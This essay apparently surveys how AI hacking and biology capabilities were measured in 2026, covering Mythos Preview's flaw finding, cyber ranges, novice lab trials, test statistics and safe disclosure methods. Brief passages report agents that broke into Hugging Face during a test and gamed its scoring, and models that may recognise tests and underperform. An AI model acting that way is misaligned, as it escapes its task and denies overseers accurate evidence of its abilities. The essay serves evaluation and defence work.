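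Spending is a confounder here because it changed at the same time as the supposed cause and could have produced the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model finds one serious flaw per $10,000 of use. An organisation that raises its spending from $100,000 to $360,000 could then find 36 flaws instead of 10 without any improvement in the model. Later totals have the same problem, because Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

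A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code. Anthropic came fairly close with a private test on about 1,000 open-source projects, in which each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. But a model that works longer on each run also costs more, so the budgets may not have been equal. Anthropic also reports that, with help from Mythos Preview, Mozilla's engineers repaired 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. This result is more striking but harder to interpret, because the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched the later one harder.

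AISLE, a company with a rival system for finding software flaws, tested much cheaper models on Anthropic's showcase examples. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an attacker complete control of some servers. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected that flaw, including a small one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

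Critics replied that AISLE had made the task much easier. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE told the models which code to look at and hinted at the type of flaw. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the models caught the flaw in 18 of 18 trials but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18 trials on code without it. An alarm was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present as when it was absent. At that rate, if one piece of code in 1,000 had a serious flaw, someone would have to sort through more than 600 false alarms for each real one.

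AISLE then ran small models across entire codebases, without picking out the relevant code first. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the models detected the FreeBSD flaw again and also found new bugs in FreeBSD that its maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are the better evidence, because AISLE could not have known about them beforehand. They show that useful searching doesn't require a model like Mythos, but they don't show that small models are as good at it.

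### What happened at curl

The sceptics' favourite example is curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of other products. Mythos Preview reported five security flaws in it, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false alarms, while Garrity counts three false alarms and one ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. He also praised the report's description of about 20 ordinary bugs, which contained hardly any false alarms.

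Curl was a difficult target for Mythos because other AI tools had already examined the code. SecurityWeek reports that these tools had helped identify 200 to 300 issues, including at least a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities. Another SecurityWeek article (2026) credits AISLE's system with six officially recorded curl flaws this year. Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools had found everything in curl that Mythos could have found.

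That may be right, but they had not found everything. In October curl's developers prepared fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities at once, one of them rated high, a rating they had given only twice since 2021 (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Some of these flaws may have been in code written after the Mythos scan, and Stenberg didn't say which tools or people had found the October ones. Still, the scan probably missed a good deal, which supports Stenberg's verdict better than the single finding did.

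Curl later joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which doesn't say which model the service uses. In November the service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the other four were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something worth fixing, but only five (11%) identified a security flaw. Stenberg thought the reports were good but that the service labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities, though he added that curl had recently raised its own standard for what counts as one.

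In June, Epoch AI judged it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The evidence since then mostly supports the claim about false alarms, but the claim about severity looks doubtful, given how often maintainers have lowered Claude's ratings.

### Building exploits

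The evidence about exploits is much less mixed. Anthropic asked two models to write working exploits for a set of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

Mythos Preview also wrote a complete exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, with no human help after the initial request. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the standard protections didn't apply to that code. Another company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it.

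Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. That is true of the flaws an attacker could reach over a network, which the model could not exploit even after several thousand scans. But the article left out nearly a dozen cases, reported by Carlini and colleagues, in which Mythos combined two to four flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of a Linux machine. The failure over a network still matters because an attacker would need some access to the machine before using these combined flaws.

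Outside researchers published two harder tests in May. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A program scores the attempts. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code using 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the same standard tools, though one other model did it twice with a specially built set.

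The second test was ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The test's designers had switched off some normal security protections. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on both tests, but ExploitBench's designers later checked the results and transcripts.

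Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview's score was about seven months ahead of that line. The 90% interval is three to 13 months, so the jump is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Many of the scores came from the companies that built the models, so the index isn't fully independent of them.

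The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump by measuring how long human experts need for the tasks a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that the length of task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than this trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

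### Why GPT-5.5 seemed just as good

People who said that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were often citing real results. The confusion arose partly because Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy saved before Anthropic finished developing the model, and GPT-5.5 was very close to that version. In April, Anthropic gave its partners a later, much stronger version. On a simulated network attack that AISI calls "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 and the early version each succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the later version succeeded in six.

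The other problem was saturated benchmarks, on which both models scored so near the maximum that the tests alone couldn't show which was better. AISI had six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

A test can also be saturated at a score well below 100%. Because roughly a third of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. By that measure, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 584 possible tasks, or about 27%, which leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher.

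### Attacking a whole network

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one program on one machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker also has to find other machines, steal passwords and repeat the process many times without losing track of the plan. AISI first tested the skills separately, using capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

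AISI then tested whether models could combine these skills on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network. The range has 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's first round of tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average is more informative than the three full completions because it also counts how far the model got in the other seven attempts.

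Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack power stations or factories. In AISI's tests, the later version became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also completed The Last Ones twice as often as Mythos Preview had, though ten attempts are too few to show that its true success rate had doubled. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit, so the tests may understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

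Results on a test built by another company, the security firm Irregular, show the same pattern. The test requires a model to carry out attacks from beginning to end. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from Anthropic's main product line, completed 16.6%. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June, completed 36.7%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once it had been given network access. AISI was careful to limit this claim to what its ranges could show. The model started inside the network, so the tests did not measure whether it could get in, and the simulated companies were easy to attack.

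### Beating defenders

Both software and organisations can have defences, and Mythos Preview has beaten some software defences. Carlini and colleagues write that their exploits for previously unknown flaws worked against systems with every protection switched on. Mythos Preview failed against other software defences, including Linux's protections against attacks over a network. It also found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

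Organisations also have people and monitoring tools that look for intruders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The stronger results in May came from the same undefended ranges, so they did not settle the question. AISI was planning to add defenders to future tests.

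The July intrusion into Hugging Face is relevant because the company was running live systems and took about two days to cut the agents off. But the agents were OpenAI's, so we can't conclude anything definite about Mythos from their success.

### Waiting for the harm

Anthropic forecast that severe consequences would follow once models like Mythos had spread. For most of 2026, it has controlled who could use its own. Since June it has sold the general public a version with hacking blocked, and in October it opened a wider programme that gives approved security professionals access to models including Mythos 5.1. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available in six to 12 months. The earliest date in that range was late November.

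The forecast that such skills would spread looks right so far. GPT-5.5 equalled the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, and by August OpenAI was worried enough about its Astra model to restrict work on it. The forecast of harm is much harder to check. Anthropic's updates and dashboard count flaws rather than attacks, so they can't show whether successful attacks have risen. The forecast, like Panetta's, also has no deadline.

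The 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix are a concern because an attacker with a similar model might find the same ones. Fixing them creates a different risk, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was and many users are slow to install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled researchers have typically needed days or weeks for such work.

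Some defenders are already overloaded with vulnerability reports. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not write fixes fast enough. The curl team had spent so much time on reports from many sources, AI-assisted and otherwise, that it refused to accept any during July. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the month a great relief. He said he would be surprised if it had given attackers an advantage, but that it was too early to know.

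## Choosing a test that can support the claim

People who disagreed about Mythos had often relied on different tests. Biology has the same problem, with wider gaps between the results. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That summer, novices in a laboratory who could use o3 and similar models were no more likely to finish a set of virus-building exercises than novices who had only the internet. Someone could quote the first result to alarm the public or the second to reassure it.

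*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. For example, a model's success at spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed.

### Five designs

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so developers can easily repeat it on every new model. For years, low scores were useful because the developer of a model that knew less than virologists did could argue that it would be little help to somebody building a weapon. METR points out that developers could no longer make this argument once models began to outscore the experts. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes one reason for thinking it safe. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and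 colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

In a hands-on task, the model does the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents software tools and has them carry out practical molecular biology tasks. Its designers collected 175 hours of work by human experts for comparison, and the agents matched or beat the experts. The designers also checked one task in a real laboratory, since an answer can satisfy a scoring program and still not work in practice. A cyber range is a hands-on task set in a whole simulated network.

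A randomised uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system, then compares how often they succeed. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design or the quantity measured. What a trial can show also depends on what the AI is compared with. The AI company Reflection asked novices to plan a dangerous biological project using either its Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model, to estimate how much releasing Beam would add to the risk (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The small trial found no statistically significant difference between the two, but both models could still have helped a great deal.

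Field data are records of what people did with a model outside a test, and they only include what somebody noticed. Records of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking are one example. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends field tests and usage data for studying effects on society, and notes that research benchmarks don't capture the complexity of the real world.

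| Design | Strongest sentence after a positive result | Strongest sentence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | The model answered these questions better than the experts who took the same test. | Prompted in this way, the model could not answer these questions. |
| Hands-on task | The model did this task by itself with these tools. | The model did not do it in this many attempts, with these tools and this budget. |
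| Simulated network | The model can take over this network from this starting point without human help. | The model's success rate on this network, with this budget, is probably below a stated limit. |
| Randomised uplift trial | Access to the model made people like these more likely to succeed at this task than people with the comparison tools. | For people like these, any improvement on this task was probably smaller than a stated limit. |
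| Field data | People have used the model for this at least this many times. | Nobody checking these records has found such a case. |

### Novices with and without AI

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the work did not know who had used AI.

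Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, whether participants finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. At the top of that range, about 17 in 100 novices would succeed with AI, compared with seven in 100 without it.

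Other results favoured the AI group. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

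The computer tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%.

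| Test | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Up to 10 novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 times the score (no interval given) |
| All eight sets of computer tasks | 57 novices | About 5% | Over 17% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 153 novices | 6.6% | 5.2% | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Typical laboratory task, estimated afterwards | 153 novices | – | – | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

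Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is still a large effect, and the interval excludes a small one. The virology comparison is less secure, because only ten of the 57 people took the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. The low starting score also inflates the virology ratio. An answer counted as correct only if the person identified every true statement in a list of at least four, and someone guessing at a list of four would do that about 6% of the time.

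Earlier trials were even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025. Anthropic's study had eight people and found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten people, found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's report on its trial of 153 novices, carefully states that AI gave no statistically significant advantage "on our most demanding measure". Shortening this to "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" understates the danger, because the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

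### How high scores and a small effect can both be right

This is partly because novices don't get as much out of a model as they could. Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25%. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

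Manual skill also matters. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it. When few people have the manual skill, even a large gain in knowledge may add few successes. Suppose only 10% of novices can do the bench work, and AI raises the share who have a correct plan from 50% to 90%. If having the skill and having a correct plan are independent, overall success rises from 5% to 9%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that means about four successes without AI and seven with it, too small a difference to distinguish from luck.

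The real trial had this problem. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

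The models also gave bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on one task in which participants had to choose materials before starting the bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that the others lacked the manual skill. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

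If better advice had brought all 60 people who requested materials up to that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it weakens the argument that inexperience alone held the novices back. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, warning biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience for protection at all. The cell-growing results support their warning, since more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard, but the results for the core tasks as a whole don't, because about 94% of all participants failed to complete them.

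### How quickly a trial ages

METR reports that companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

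A negative result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If novices succeed with the help of a 2025 model, they will presumably succeed with a better one too, unless its safeguards stop them. If they fail, the result applies to models that most people have since stopped using, so reports of a negative result should always name the models and give the date.

METR, one of whose researchers helped run the laboratory trial, proposes holding a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Staff were harder to find than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals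 a danger, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

### Why failure is weak evidence

When a model fails a test, the reason may be that it lacks the ability. There are at least four other possible reasons.

A model may score low because the testers gave it too little computing budget. Some models keep improving with more attempts or longer reasoning, and the later version of Mythos Preview did so until it reached the AI Security Institute's spending limit. Testers can run the same task at several budgets to see whether the scores level off. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the highest one is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

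Poor tooling has a similar effect. A model that can't run code or keep notes may fail at something it could otherwise do. Testers try several sets of tools and report the best result, but they usually have days or weeks to do this. METR notes that outsiders may spend months building better tools after a release.

Refusals are a third cause, because a model that declines to answer looks like one that doesn't know the answer. Refusal rates also change over time. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which repeated the same 542 biology prompts at intervals, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November. Testers therefore count refusals separately, or ask the developer for a version without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and the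 public version may do less, though perhaps not much less. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards. Their summary says that these people "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, because the 89.6% would also include anyone who never mentioned safeguards.

A model may do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Testers can make a test look like ordinary work and read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, because a sudden large improvement suggests it already had the ability. None of these methods can guarantee that a model is showing its full ability.

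A success is usually stronger evidence, but it needs checking too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to produce their test's hidden strings without doing the hacking, and a few of Zhang's participants discovered that some of their questions were posted online.

### What ten attempts can show

Even a perfectly designed test gives uncertain results if testers run it only a few times. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on its first simulated network, a rate of 30%, but luck could have put that figure far from the true rate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below that range, the chance of three or more successes would be less than 2.5%, and if it were above, so would the chance of three or fewer.

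For a model that fails every time, only the upper limit matters. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so ten failures still allow a success rate of about 26%. The limit falls slowly as the number of attempts rises.

| Result | What it allows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | A true rate between about 7% and 65% |
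| 0 in 10 | A true rate up to about 26% |
| 0 in 100 | A true rate up to about 3% |
| 0 in 300 | A true rate up to about 1% |
| 12 in 12 | A true rate of at least about 78% |

The last four rows use a one-sided limit. Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test (0.95¹⁰), but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attackers may have fewer chances, since a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

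These limits also cover only chance variation between attempts. Ten attempts on one simulated network can't show how the model would do on a different network, even if the results are consistent.

### Tests outgrown in 2026

By the summer, many of the public hacking tests were saturated. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning in Stanford University's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells AI-run attack testing, but the official testers had reached a similar conclusion. The US government had given its agencies until August 1 to create a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models.

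Britain's AISI built harder cyber ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than the network Mythos Preview completed in April, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

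That is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can find its own way through a reasonably secure network. It doesn't show whether the model could beat active defenders, because Zero Energy had none. AISI had also switched off the model's hacking safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The range is also saturated, because two models already have perfect scores.

Biology testers are replacing quiz questions with tasks closer to research. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent can re-create a specialised biology program whose developers have published only part of it. If a model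 can do this, withholding the rest offers less protection.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several more of OpenAI's new tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have found the answers online. But with so few results, the test can detect only large differences between models. Another test measures how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself, but the laboratory is simulated and the organisms are harmless stand-ins.

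None of these newer tests measures what a novice could do in a real laboratory with a 2026 model. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

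## Letting outsiders check without spreading the danger

A tester who publishes everything others need to repeat a dangerous result may also be teaching attackers. For example, attackers could use the same exploit that would convince a sceptic that a model can break into a server. Several partial solutions follow, ordered roughly from most to least revealing.

| What the finder does | What the public gets | What this proves |
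|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full result | Everything, sometimes including the method | That the result is correct |
| Tells the software's maintainer first and publishes after the repair | Nothing at first, the details later | That the flaw was real |
| Publishes a zero-knowledge proof | The fact that a named program has a flaw | That the finder knows how to trigger it |
| Lets an outside tester in | A summary | As much as the tester's access and independence allow |
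| Publishes a cryptographic commitment | A fingerprint | That a document existed by a certain date |
| Makes a statement | Whatever the finder chooses to include | Nothing beyond the speaker's word |

### Results that prove themselves

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to make a very large number. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that the company RSA had set as a public challenge more than 20 years earlier. Finding the factors took a great deal of computing, but anyone can multiply them on a home computer in a fraction of a second and compare the result with the published number, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust Weis or Anthropic that they are correct. However, this check doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

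Another result was almost as easy to check. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves, formulas that computers use to sign data and protect connections. The National Security Agency had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, without explaining them, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda describes writing a separate version of the procedure to verify the claim.

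A match like this can't be luck. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, while 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds. Even if every second gave a million candidates, the chance of any candidate matching a particular published seed by accident would be about 4 in 10³⁵.

Valsorda also noted that the procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and that nobody has worked out why the others are missing. Choosing between two random seeds would let someone plant a weakness only if the weakness were fairly common, so a backdoor now looks much less likely than it did.

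Neither result gave attackers much help. Few systems still use RSA keys as short as 896 bits, and Anthropic told readers that they didn't need to do anything about the seeds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. These were also of little help to attackers, since neither affected any system in use. One is on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other is on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

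The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES one, as the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. The attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anybody with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a claimed speed-up, which nobody can confirm just by seeing it recover a key. A proof that a computer has checked line by line can help, but an expert still has to make sure the theorem means what people think it means.

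### Commitments and their dates

A cryptographic commitment suits a finding that is too dangerous to publish yet. It works in four steps.

1. The finder writes down the details and adds a long random number.
2. The finder runs the text through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it or to make a different text that matches.
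3. The finder publishes the fingerprint somewhere that other people will record the date.
4. Once publication is safe, the finder releases the text and the random number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint.

The random number stops attackers from guessing the text. Suppose the text gave only the faulty line of a ten-million-line program and which of 20 kinds of fault it contained. Without the random number, an attacker could compute all 200 million possible fingerprints in minutes and see which one matched.

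Anthropic's public ledger of commitments for flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other models had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. An entry starts as a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has reported the flaw. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. It keeps the fingerprints of withdrawn findings and marks them as withdrawn.

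Keeping the withdrawn entries matters because commitments are easy to abuse. Someone who commits separately to all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses can later open the correct one and appear to have predicted the tosses. Readers can detect this only if they can see the other 1,023 commitments.

The dates in the ledger are its weak point. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint or first listed it. To prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw in April, a reader needs a copy of the fingerprint that someone outside Anthropic saved in April. Even then, the fingerprint proves only that the document existed, and a company could commit to a report of a flaw that isn't real.

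### Waiting for the repair

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. Ninety days is a common deadline. Without a deadline, a slow maintainer could leave users exposed indefinitely, and an attacker might find the same flaw in the meantime.

Reporting a flaw to a project's maintainers brings in people who know the software well and did not make the claim. For just over a third of its reports, Anthropic first had one of six outside security firms reproduce the flaw and rate its severity. By November 2, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its 5,087 reports (71%), which means only that they had replied.

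Anthropic has published enough detail for readers to check its summaries. It reports that the outside firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, but the full table shows much lower agreement for the most severe category. The firms agreed with 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings (56%) and 1,079 of its 1,128 "high" ratings (96%). Quoting the 88% to support a claim about critical flaws would overstate the evidence.

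Coordinated disclosure works best when one maintainer can repair the flaw. If the weakness is in the mathematics of a widely used code, thousands of organisations have to replace the code, which can take years.

### Proving that an exploit exists

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides both balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which is red.

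For software, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this program write outside its memory". The finder runs the program on the secret input and turns every step into equations. A checker then tests the equations at random points without seeing the input. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar et al., 2023) showed that this can work for known flaws in real programs, including OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had designed a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic-curve encryption, without publishing the design.

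Producing the proof can take thousands of times as much computing as running the program, so proofs are much easier for a small program than for a whole browser or network. The harm must also be something a computer can check, so a proof can show that a program writes outside its memory but not that the flaw could shut down a hospital. Attackers can learn where to look from a proof that names the program, and the proof can't show whether an AI or a person found the flaw.

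A supervised challenge is often simpler. An outsider puts a secret file on a fresh server and asks the finder to retrieve it, or creates a new encryption key and asks the finder to break it. The outsider may learn how the attack works by recording it, so the finder has to trust them. Most outside testing of AI models requires the same trust.

### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

The British government funds the AI Security Institute. Companies voluntarily give it access to their models, sometimes including versions without safeguards. Its reports on hacking state the number of attempts, the spending limit and whether the simulated network had defenders. Readers can therefore judge how widely a result applies, even though the institute keeps some details of its tests private.

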